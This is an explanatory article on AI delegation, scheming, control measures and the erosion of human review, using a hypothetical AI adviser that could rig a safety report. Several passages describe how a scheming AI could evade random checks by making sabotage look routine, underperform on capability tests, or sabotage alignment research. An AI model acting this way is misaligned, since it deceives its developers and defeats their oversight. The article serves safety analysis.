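# Why handing critical work to AI eventually requires positive trust in its alignment

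## What does it mean to hand critical work to an AI?

AI alignment is the field of research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The companies that build the most capable systems now use them to build the next ones. The systems write software, run experiments and test new models for dangerous behaviour. Some of this work is critical, meaning that a serious error could do irreversible damage. Critical work includes AI safety research, decisions about when to train a more powerful system, and advice to governments on regulating AI.

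Researchers disagree about when it is reasonable to let AI systems do critical work. According to one influential argument, people can safely use a fairly weak AI system without knowing its goals, as long as they check what it produces and limit what it can do. On this view, the checks stop working as the systems improve, and anyone who relies on an AI for critical work then needs good reason to believe that it is not secretly working against them.

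### A company asks its AI about the successor

Suppose a company has an AI system, the adviser, that is about as good at AI research as the company's best staff. The company has designed a more capable successor and wants to know whether it is safe to build. The company gives the adviser the training plan, the data, a small prototype and a week of computing time. The adviser runs several thousand experiments, returns a 300-page report, and recommends on the last page that the company go ahead.

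The recommendation could be wrong because the adviser made a mistake. It could also be wrong because the adviser learned in training that people reward reassuring reports, and so produced one. That would be a failure of *alignment*, which means an AI system's actually pursuing what its developers or users intend, including where nobody can check. But it would involve no plan against the company. *Scheming* does involve one: a scheming AI covertly and strategically pursues goals of its own while appearing to cooperate. A scheming adviser might recommend a dangerous successor because the successor would share its goals, and it would take care that the report looked like honest work. (Researchers who speak of an AI's goals need not suppose that it has feelings. They mean outcomes towards which its behaviour reliably steers.)

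If the company's staff can rerun the key experiments, follow the reasoning and confirm the conclusion, they can use the adviser's work without taking its word for anything. This is *human verification*, in which a person establishes that a piece of AI work is sound, by their own judgement or with tools. *Deference* is acting on an AI system's work or judgement without being able to check it adequately. The successor question encourages deference because part of it is a *hard-to-check task*, one that has no clear test of success and whose results people can't judge reliably. Staff can confirm that the prototype passed a given test, but they have no comparable way to confirm that the full-sized system will behave well in situations that no test reproduces.

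The company can also take *precautions*, which means checking an AI system's work and limiting what it can do to try to keep it safe to use even if it is scheming. (Much of the literature calls this "AI control".) The company can keep the adviser off the internet, set a second AI to watch its actions, and inspect a sample of its experiments. Good precautions give the company confidence that the adviser could not do much harm if it tried. *Positive trust* is well-grounded confidence in what the adviser is trying to do. A company can easily have either kind of confidence without the other. For example, it might be certain that the adviser cannot escape from its servers and still have no idea whether to believe page 300.

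### Checking the output and checking the process

The company could look in two places for reasons to believe page 300, which the philosopher Carlsmith describes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* When somebody wants to know whether the output O of a process P has a property X, an evaluation is output-focused to the extent that it examines O, and process-focused to the extent that it examines P. Carlsmith's example is checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate. An output-focused evaluator would read the book and try to understand its claims, while a process-focused one would ask about the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through.

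For the adviser's report, output-focused evaluation means reading the 300 pages and repeating experiments. It can also mean asking other AI systems to find flaws in the argument. This is a form of *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Process-focused evaluation means asking how the company trained the adviser, how well the adviser has answered questions whose answers the company already knew, and what researchers can tell about its internal workings.

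Most real evaluations mix the two, sometimes without anyone noticing. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is so detailed and consistent. The detective's judgement of the story also depends on a belief about Bob, that he could not invent a false story of that quality. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same story would be much weaker evidence. Carlsmith also describes an employer whose code review catches innocent mistakes but would miss a bug that an employee had hidden on purpose. The employer can still rely on the review if there are separate grounds for thinking that the employee is not hiding anything.

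The detective relies on a limit to what Bob *can* do, while the employer relies on what the employee is *trying* to do. Both are beliefs about the process, but the detective's kind of assurance weakens as an AI system becomes more capable. Greater capability alone does not undermine the employer's kind, although a more capable schemer would be better at faking the evidence for it. Positive trust is the employer's kind of assurance. It is a conclusion about the system that did the work, and a reader cannot reach it from the work alone.

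Carlsmith treats gathering evidence for such a conclusion as a problem of generalization. People want to predict how an AI will behave on work they cannot evaluate well from how it behaves on work they can. Part of the evidence is behavioural. If people can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three, they can train an AI on problems of difficulty one, see whether it also does well at difficulty two, and treat the result as a clue about difficulty three. The rest comes from transparency methods, which inspect what goes on inside the system. With strong enough tools, a company could learn that the adviser was trying its hardest even where nobody could grade the result.

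As Carlsmith notes, the physics method does not work on schemers. A schemer has good reason to do well at the levels of difficulty people can grade, so a good record there is poor evidence of how it will do at other levels. This is why so much of the debate about deference is about scheming, even though an AI can be unreliable in many other ways.

### Deference comes in degrees

The company can defer to the adviser on some parts of the report and not others. It might accept the adviser's summary of ten thousand log files, have its own staff repeat the twenty most important experiments, and leave the final decision to a committee. It would then be deferring on the log files but not on the experiments. Whether it defers on the final decision depends on how much the committee can add to the adviser's recommendation.

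Ryan Greenblatt set out the full range in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood is a nonprofit known for its work on precautions against scheming). At one end, developers treat an AI as maximally untrusted: they assume that it is a worst-case schemer and rely on precautions alone. At the other end is full deference, which Greenblatt defines by two conditions:

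- The developers no longer have control. If the AI were egregiously misaligned, or were otherwise systematically trying to acquire power for its own ends, they would be in trouble.
- They use and trust the AI for everything.

"Everything" here includes strategic decisions, virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, and the management of *outside risk*, which is danger from sources other than the developer's own AI system, such as a reckless competitor.

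Both conditions are matters of degree. A company might have precautions that would stop a clumsy schemer but not a brilliant one. It might defer to AIs on some hard-to-check questions while people keep answering others. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt expects deference on particular tasks to become important well before full deference does. If AIs were safe to defer to on everything except strategy, for example, he suggests that humans could keep making the strategic choices until later AIs were fit to take over.

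Full deference in this sense still leaves some decisions to humans. Greenblatt wants the AIs to remain corrigible, meaning roughly that they keep accepting correction from some group of humans or an institution that humans ultimately run. He also wants humans to keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how Earth should be governed.

*Handover* is the point at which AI systems do nearly all of the critical work and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety. Researchers also call it "hand-off" or "passing the buck". A company can pass this point while its staff still approve every deployment, if their approval has become a formality. In the running case, the committee's signature gives the company little protection if the committee would have approved a report that the adviser had subtly rigged.

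AI can do all the research without a handover having happened. Carlsmith points out that AIs could perform every task in alignment research as well as the best human experts while people still contributed to safety. The AIs might do the research on their own while people evaluated the results as they came out and stepped in only when they found a problem. This would not be a handover as long as people could find the problems.

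### How much companies had delegated by late 2026

Most of the public figures are self-reported by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

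These numbers should be read with caution. Infobae, in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's prospectus does not define a "contribution" or make clear how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics, and it sells the coding tool whose success the figures advertise.

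AI's share of research is harder to measure than its share of code. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company put the share at under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and humans still supervise the work that Claude leads.

In one project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between what the weak supervisor would achieve alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing. They designed every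 experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The rubric gave people a way to judge the output, but there is no such rubric for the adviser's question about its successor.

An outside assessment followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express summarised the findings in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions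 will play a larger role soon". In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish interpreted METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

This is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but outsiders cannot check all of it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

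Comparable detail about other companies is scarce. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that could advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

None of these figures measures deference. Whether AI writes 10% of a company's code or 90%, the company could check every line of it or none. Business Standard reported from the same filing that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, which is the detail closest to the running case. How far that amounts to deference depends on how well people can check the audits.

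### The argument in premises

The case for positive trust has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Precautions keep a possibly scheming AI safe to use only as long as people can adequately check what it does.
2. Beyond some level of capability, people can no longer check critical work adequately, even with tools and AI assistance.
3. Developers or governments will want AI systems beyond that level to do critical work.
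4. If such a system may be scheming, no other safeguard can make up for the missing checks.
5. Therefore, handing critical work to such a system requires positive trust.

Premise 2 covers only critical work, so other tasks may stay checkable. The company might always be able to tell whether the adviser's code runs faster, and lose only the ability to tell whether its safety report is sound. Redwood Research supports premise 3 by arguing that, as AI systems improve, a developer who refuses to defer to them on a growing number of decisions falls behind competitors who do. Premise 4 has to cover every substitute anyone might propose, including rewards for good behaviour and AI systems that police one another.

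In the conclusion, "requires" means that a handover would not be justified without trust. A company that followed its adviser's recommendation with no grounds for trust might still be lucky and come to no harm. The argument also doesn't show that trust is enough, since an adviser with no hidden goals could still have poor judgement about its successor. The conclusion applies only if the work is handed over, so somebody who accepts all four premises can gather evidence that the adviser is trustworthy or decline to hand the work over.

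## Why can precautions replace trust while AI systems are weak?

A company that knows nothing about its AI's goals can still limit the damage the AI could do. A scheming AI has to intend harm and also succeed at it, so the chance of deliberate harm is a product:

*chance of deliberate harm = chance that the system intends it × chance that it succeeds if it does*

Precautions make an AI less likely to succeed if it tries to cause harm, while positive trust means having good grounds to think that it is unlikely to have bad intent. IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this distinction, in which "capability control" limits an advanced AI's abilities and "motivation selection" tries to give it goals that serve human interests.

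Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that the adviser, the AI that recommended building its own successor, is scheming. That is alarming, but if a scheming adviser would have only a 1% chance of succeeding at anything seriously harmful, the risk of serious harm is 0.3%. Now suppose the successor is just as likely to be scheming but would have a 90% chance of success. The risk is then 27%. To get it back to 0.3% without better precautions, the company would have to reduce the chance of scheming from 30% to about 0.33%.

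Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that an AI system is safe to deploy. It gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, meaning something like billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and recommends lower limits for worse outcomes. With a limit of 0.1%, the company could tolerate a 10% chance that the weak adviser is scheming, but only about a 0.11% chance that the successor is.

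The formula ignores honest mistakes, and the chance of success has to cover the whole period of use. If the adviser had an independent 1% chance of succeeding each month and nobody noticed its failed attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten months would be nearly 10%, and the overall risk would be nearly 3%.

The two factors also affect each other. An AI deciding whether to act against its developers would presumably consider its odds of success, so good precautions may stop a badly motivated system from trying. But greater capability improves those odds, and Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research essay on deference, also expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme. The 27% figure may therefore be too low, because it holds intent fixed at 30%.

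### What precautions need in order to work

The adviser's chance of success stays at 1% only if people can judge what it produces, its options for doing harm are limited, and people catch mistakes while they can still undo them.

The staff must be able to judge the AI adviser's output even when the adviser is kept in a sealed room, because the company takes its report out of the room and acts on it. If the staff can't tell a rigged report from a sound one, the adviser can do harm without internet access, because the company will follow the report and build the dangerous successor itself.

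Carlsmith points out in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that an AI's options depend on its abilities and its surroundings. A developer can avoid giving a system abilities that its job doesn't need. It can also harden the surroundings with both active defenses, which watch and respond like prison guards, and passive ones, like prison bars. But these limits can make an AI less useful, because many of the options that would let it do harm also let it do good work. An adviser that couldn't run experiments, for example, would be safer but of little use.

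Whether people catch mistakes in time depends partly on how much they check. If staff check one action in a thousand, chosen at random, and a harmful plan takes five actions, there is a 99.5% chance that they check none of the five. Checking more takes more time and money. It also matters how quickly they check. A review that finishes the next morning is quick enough for a report but much too slow for an action that takes effect within a minute.

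Even a timely warning is useful only if there is something safe to do next. Usually there is, since the company can switch the adviser off and lose only a day's work. Carlsmith's counterexample is an AI fighting a war, where freezing the system might let the enemy invade. The adviser's recommendation lies between these cases, because the company can reverse its decision without much loss until it trains the successor, but perhaps not afterwards.

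### Measuring ability and measuring intent

Ability is easier to measure than intent because testers can supply the bad intent themselves. They can tell the adviser to attempt something harmful in a safe simulation of its real surroundings, train it to do as well as it can, and see how far it gets. If intent were as easy to measure, the company could check whether the adviser was scheming and skip most of the precautions.

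In the procedure Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways the system might cause a catastrophe. The team then designs tasks that the system could complete if it were able to carry out those plans. If the system fails the tasks even after being trained to pass them, the developer has evidence that it can't carry out the plans. The team also tests whether the system could carry out the plans with precautions in place. Throughout, the developer assumes the worst about the system's motives, so the result doesn't depend on knowing its real motives.

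There is no comparable test for intent, because a scheming adviser would behave well whenever the staff were watching. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling out such pretence will probably take fundamental research advances.

Measurements of ability can be wrong. A scheming system might deliberately do badly on the test. Carlsmith suggests that developers could notice this if they got better at predicting a system's abilities from its training, since a surprisingly poor score would then look suspicious. The red team might also miss a plan that the system would think of.

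Published evidence doesn't yet show a clear advantage for tests of ability over tests of motive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control. It rated the evidence on autonomous replication, which is largely a question of ability, as "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. Strategic deception, which is closer to a question of motive, had the broadest evidence and was rated "weakly plausible". No study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over to real use, and the systems dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The advantage of ability tests is therefore mostly theoretical. A developer can make them more realistic and thorough without first finding out the system's motives.

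### Why the protection expires

The adviser's 1% chance of success depends on both the adviser and the precautions around it. If the company replaces the adviser with a smarter one and keeps the same precautions, it has to estimate the chance again.

Carlsmith worries most about what he calls superhuman strategies. These are plans for gaining power that people could not have thought of in advance, or could not recognise as dangerous while an AI was carrying them out. People can't deliberately block a plan they never imagined, and they can't interrupt one that looks like ordinary work. A plan with both features defeats all the conditions, because the output looks fine, nobody knew to block the harmful option, and nobody sees a mistake to undo.

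Precautions could start to fail before AI systems are smarter than the people guarding against them. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other protecting it. The one on guard might be able to think of any given method of theft and still find that there were too many to block. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) similarly argues that a developer who relies on precautions against manipulation has to claim that the red team's attacks are at least as good as any the AI system could devise, which is hard to defend once the system is about as capable as a human expert.

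The *maximum controllable capability* is the highest level of AI capability at which precautions still work and the system is still worth using. A company can pass this level in two ways. Containment can fail, so that the system can do serious harm despite the precautions, or it can hold but take more resources than the work is worth. For example, if staff need eight weeks to check a report they could have produced themselves in six, the company has no reason to use the adviser, even though the precautions work.

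Better precautions raise this maximum. It can also be higher when a task's results are easy to check, or when a company is patient rather than afraid of being overtaken. A company in a hurry might decide that good precautions cost too much and drop them, and then the remaining ones might not contain the AI.

### What would show that precautions can last?

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt writes that "once systems are sufficiently capable, control becomes infeasible". This is a judgement, and he gives no measurements to support it and doesn't say how capable a system would have to be. He also explicitly sets aside the possibility of using somewhat weaker, trusted AIs to control stronger ones.

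Other researchers expect much the same. Clymer and colleagues think developers will rely first on arguments that their systems are incapable of catastrophe, then on precautions, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on the judgment of credible AI advisers. These researchers mostly reason from the same premise, that a sufficiently capable adversary will find ways past its guards that they don't expect, so their agreement doesn't amount to several independent measurements. The premise is plausible, but a company can't use it to work out how soon its precautions will fail.

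Researchers could test Greenblatt's claim by running contests in which the attacking system is more capable than the people and AIs defending against it, and gradually widening the gap. The claim would start to look wrong if the attacker was really trying, its success rate stayed low as the gap grew, and the defence stayed practical. A mathematical guarantee that some limit holds against an attacker of any ability would be stronger evidence against it, provided the AI could do useful work within the limit.

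The phrase "sufficiently capable" makes the claim hard to refute, because its defenders could always say the threshold is a little higher. For the argument about handover, though, precautions would only need to work, on critical tasks as well as easy ones, until AIs were capable enough to take over all the critical work. If they did, a company could have that work done without first establishing what its AIs wanted.

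### Using precautions as a bridge

A company that expects its precautions to eventually fail can use the time before then to have the adviser do alignment research that people can check. It can use the results to develop better ways of telling whether the next system is scheming. In the example, the company is trying to lower the chance of bad intent from 30% to 0.33% before the chance of success rises from 1% to 90%.

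Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, and thinks that doing a lot of it could help with research that is harder to check. Suppose the adviser builds a tool for detecting hidden goals. The staff can train small models to have hidden goals they choose, keep the details from the adviser, and see whether the tool finds the goals. They learn something about the tool without having to trust the adviser.

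Greenblatt also wants developers to use large amounts of supervised AI labour before they defer to AIs. If a developer can afford only a short delay, he would spend relatively more of it at the highest capability level that the developer can make somewhat safe, because the AIs would be at their most useful while the precautions still offered some protection. Carlsmith hopes that trusted AIs might eventually help to contain much more capable ones, but he still says that heavy reliance on restricting an AI's options "should be temporary". He wants developers to use their early success to develop a mature science of AI motivation.

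If the adviser is scheming, it has the most reason to do badly at research on detecting schemers. Precautions that may stop it from causing a disaster can't make it try to do this research well. It could sabotage the research, or withhold its best ideas and let the staff conclude that the problem was too hard. Carlsmith calls getting top-quality alignment research out of scheming AIs "quite scary", and thinks it would probably require strong ways of judging the research itself.

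An adviser that isn't scheming could also mislead the company. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI research agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if they weren't trying to sabotage anything. Some of the research would contain errors that nobody detects, and people or AIs could combine even correct results into an overconfident conclusion. The hidden-goal detector might pass every test on the small models, but the staff would still have to decide whether it would work on the successor, whose goals nobody planted and which may be capable enough to recognise the test.

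## Why does human review fall behind as AI does more of the work?

The company's staff might be able to check any one piece of the adviser's work but not all of it. AI systems produce work faster than people can read it, and a company can start more copies of an AI faster than it can hire reviewers. Review may therefore fail even if the AI systems are no more capable than the staff.

### Ten thousand tasks a day

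Suppose the company runs many copies of the adviser, which together complete 10,000 research tasks a day. Each task would take a person four hours. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, or 24 minutes, checking everything takes 4,000 hours a day. The company has 100 reviewers who each work eight hours a day. In their combined 800 hours, they can check 2,000 tasks, a fifth of the total.

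Suppose also that the reviewers choose tasks at random and catch 80% of the flaws in the tasks they check. Then:

*chance of catching one flawed task = 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%*

*chance of catching at least one of ten flawed tasks = 1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 83%*

Reviewers who check an AI's work at random will probably catch it if it has to sabotage ten tasks to get what it wants, but probably not if it has to sabotage only one. If the AI expects the company to retrain it or switch it off after catching it once, random checks give it a good reason not to misbehave repeatedly. They do much less to deter one decisive act, such as rigging the experiment that determines whether the company builds the successor.

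The 83% also depends on reviewers catching or missing each flaw independently. Suppose instead that all ten flaws are of the same kind, and there is an 80% chance that the reviewers can recognise that kind. If they can, they catch every such flaw in the tasks they check; otherwise they catch none. The chance of catching at least one of the ten is then about 71%, and checking every task would raise it only to 80%.

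Random checking also catches a smaller share of flawed tasks as output grows. If the adviser's copies double their output and the company hires nobody, the chance of catching any given flawed task falls to 8%, and the chance of catching at least one of ten flawed tasks falls to about 57%.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its busiest internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000 actions. A second automated system examined the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reached a human.

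If each of those 50 cases took an hour, one or two people could handle them all. Fifty may still be enough, since Anthropic's engineers also see a lot of the agents' work while directing it. But the people who handle the escalated cases see only what automated systems select, so this part of the oversight is only as good as that selection.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

Unusually detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

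The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Because developers started at different times, this helps separate the effect of AI from anything that affected the whole company at once. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide. Output per active developer rose 2.09 times, and the researchers' more cautious estimate of the part associated with AI use is a rise of 1.46 times.

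| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

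The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were 310 by the end. Of these, the number that received a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to about 65, but the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The changes also got bigger, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61.

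The measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were busier overall after merging a change that the company had labelled as AI-authored, but the extra work didn't shift towards fixing bugs over adding features. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. Someone could also reasonably argue that much of the old review may have been unnecessary.

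These figures do not measure how many flaws the reviewers missed. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has changed, because a reviewer who approved everything would also produce a high merge rate. Developers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem, and the study had no data on outages, security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain. A flaw that a scheming AI had hidden well would not show up in any of these measures. An approval without comment is also ambiguous, since the reviewer might have read every line and found nothing to say.

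The company also had unusually favourable conditions, with no limit on its spending on AI tools and many new codebases, so other companies may see smaller gains in output. But open-source software shows a similar pattern. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review at all. AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place, and the humans who took part were often instructing the agent rather than judging its work, so a count of reviews can overstate human oversight.

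### How often do people catch the errors they look at?

The example assumed that reviewers catch 80% of the flaws in the work they check. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) found a much lower rate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, used to ask users by default to approve each command before running it. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked through a coding session in a test environment. Partway through, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the approval requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

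The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it let through. Keeping the testers as a second layer would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from about 89.0% to 89.6%.

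If the company's reviewers were this inattentive and checked a random fifth of the tasks, they would have about a 2.7% chance of catching any given flawed task and about a 24% chance of catching at least one of ten flawed tasks.

There are good reasons to doubt that the company's reviewers would do so badly. The testers were not protecting their own code, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing human approval with its own automated check. In real use, people approve 97% of these requests, but most of the commands are probably safe, so a careful user would approve most of them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. They may pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, or disagree with plans more often.

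Older research on automation also gives mixed results. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

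The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online piecework site, who had no stake in the answers and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes the bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which is about AI advice to pathologists, suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

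A motivated expert might therefore catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but a flaw in safety research may be much harder to see. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) reports that an OpenAI coding model often made catastrophic errors when it wrote statistical analyses, and says it is an open question how reliably people can spot such errors. It also lists AI errors that got past review, including faulty AI-written code that caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business.

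In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of the 239 practitioners surveyed said they initially trust AI-written code changes less than human-written ones. But the survey did not observe how they review changes, and the users who approve 97% of requests might well report the same distrust.

### Reviewers who no longer know the work

A reviewer who used to write the code or run the experiments knows where mistakes tend to be easy to miss. That knowledge fades when the reviewer only reads what an AI has done. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review. The survey was small and asked about fears, so it doesn't show how much understanding they had lost. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic quotes an employee describing the days when everything breaks: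 "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Reviewers without enough time also rely on shortcuts, and AI makes some of the usual ones useless. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that academic reviewers long treated a thorough, well-written paper as a sign of careful research. This more or less worked while good writing took effort, but now that anyone can generate it, length and polish no longer separate good papers from bad ones. Similarly, the adviser's 300-page report is no longer evidence that somebody spent months thinking about the successor.

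The practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* said that when they review AI-written changes, they put more weight on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI. This is sensible as long as that person understands what the AI did. If that person has lost track too, the reviewer is indirectly relying on the AI.

### Work that doesn't wait for review

A company with a queue of unreviewed work can hold the work until somebody checks it, or let it take effect and check it later.

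Holding work back until a person has reviewed it is slow. Before AI use took off at the software company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. At the peak of the backlog, the slowest tenth took more than about 114 hours. Waiting times across the company later fell, but He and colleagues attribute this to the growing share of changes that skipped substantive human review. Changes that still received such review were taking longer than at the start.

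When work takes effect before people review it, other work gets built on top of it. In the example, if the staff find a flaw three days late, the adviser's copies have completed 30,000 more tasks by then. Some of those tasks will have used the flawed result, and the staff have to work out which. Human reviewers in Anthropic's monitoring have the same limitation, because the cases they see come from the system that examines actions after they happen.

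### How a handover can happen by default

Human oversight can end without anyone at the company proposing to end it. Reviewers who are behind start spending 10 minutes on a task instead of 24. Most of the work is fine, so nothing obviously goes wrong, and their manager concludes that 10 minutes is enough. Then the company exempts routine tasks from review and gradually counts more tasks as routine. New reviewers have never done the work themselves, and eventually the committee's signature is only a formality.

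Each of these steps could be reasonable given what people knew when they took it. Staff can see from the queue how much review delays work, but they usually can't see what a skipped review would have caught. Anthropic has described human code review as a new bottleneck in its own work, and there is always pressure to relieve a bottleneck. The software company officially measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which reflected the gain in output but not the drop in how much of the code people examined.

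Individual Claude Code users have made similar choices. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off. These users were probably trying to get through the day's work, but together they removed a large part of the human checking without anyone deciding that it was no longer necessary.

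If the adviser's copies are doing nearly all of the critical work by the time review has become a formality, the company has handed that work over by default, without anyone weighing the evidence about whether the AI deserved it. The company needs positive trust just as much as if it had handed the work over on purpose, but nobody ever has to ask for the evidence. Approvals from reviewers who were no longer really checking are almost no evidence about the AI, though the company may think otherwise after thousands of approved tasks.

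The evidence for this drift comes mostly from ordinary software, where people can usually repair a mistake. A company might be much more careful with a decision about its successor, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company can also test whether its reviewers still add anything. It could plant known flaws in the adviser's work and count how many the reviewers find. If they find almost none, the company at least knows that it isn't really checking. It could also have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the adviser's, then count how often a wrong recommendation changes a right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this measure of automation bias.

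### Aiming review and slowing down

One reply is that the company can spend its 800 hours on the tasks that could do the most damage instead of checking everything. Experienced users seem to like this approach: 11 of the 21 in the *Hedwig* survey preferred to check in at key milestones, and two more preferred to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

How well this works depends on whether people can tell which tasks are risky before checking them. Suppose the company reviews only the 20% of tasks that look most dangerous. If a flawed task has a 90% chance of being among them, the reviewers catch it 72% of the time, compared with 16% if they choose tasks at random. But a scheming AI would try to make its sabotage look routine. If that cut the chance of the flawed task being reviewed to 5%, the reviewers would catch it only 4% of the time, which is worse than choosing at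 random. The company can keep some random checks to guard against this, but they take time away from reviewing the riskiest work. It also has to pay somebody to rank 10,000 tasks a day, or rely on an AI to rank them.

The company could also slow its AI down to the speed of its reviewers. With 100 reviewers, it would finish 2,000 tasks a day instead of 10,000. That is still about 11 times what it could do without AI, since the same 100 people would finish about 180 tasks a day if they did and checked them by hand. But a competitor that didn't slow down for review could do five times as much as the company.

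Slowing down only helps if people use the time to think. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people over-rely on AI less if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. The AI's explanations can make over-reliance worse, and they help mainly when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. But a reviewer who has to decide first is redoing part of the task, and 24 minutes may be far too little time for that.

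The AI researcher John Schulman proposed a more demanding kind of approval in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023). AI systems would ask a human before any consequential action, and the human would have to understand the reasons for it, its drawbacks and its benefits. The AI might have to teach the person the background and even quiz them on it. If each approval took four hours, the company's 100 reviewers could manage 200 a day, or 2% of the adviser's tasks. Schulman called the idea deeply flawed and expected strong pressure to drop it because it would slow everything down. He also worried that regulators would use such a rule to stop AI from doing work it should be allowed to do, and that people would lose many of the benefits.

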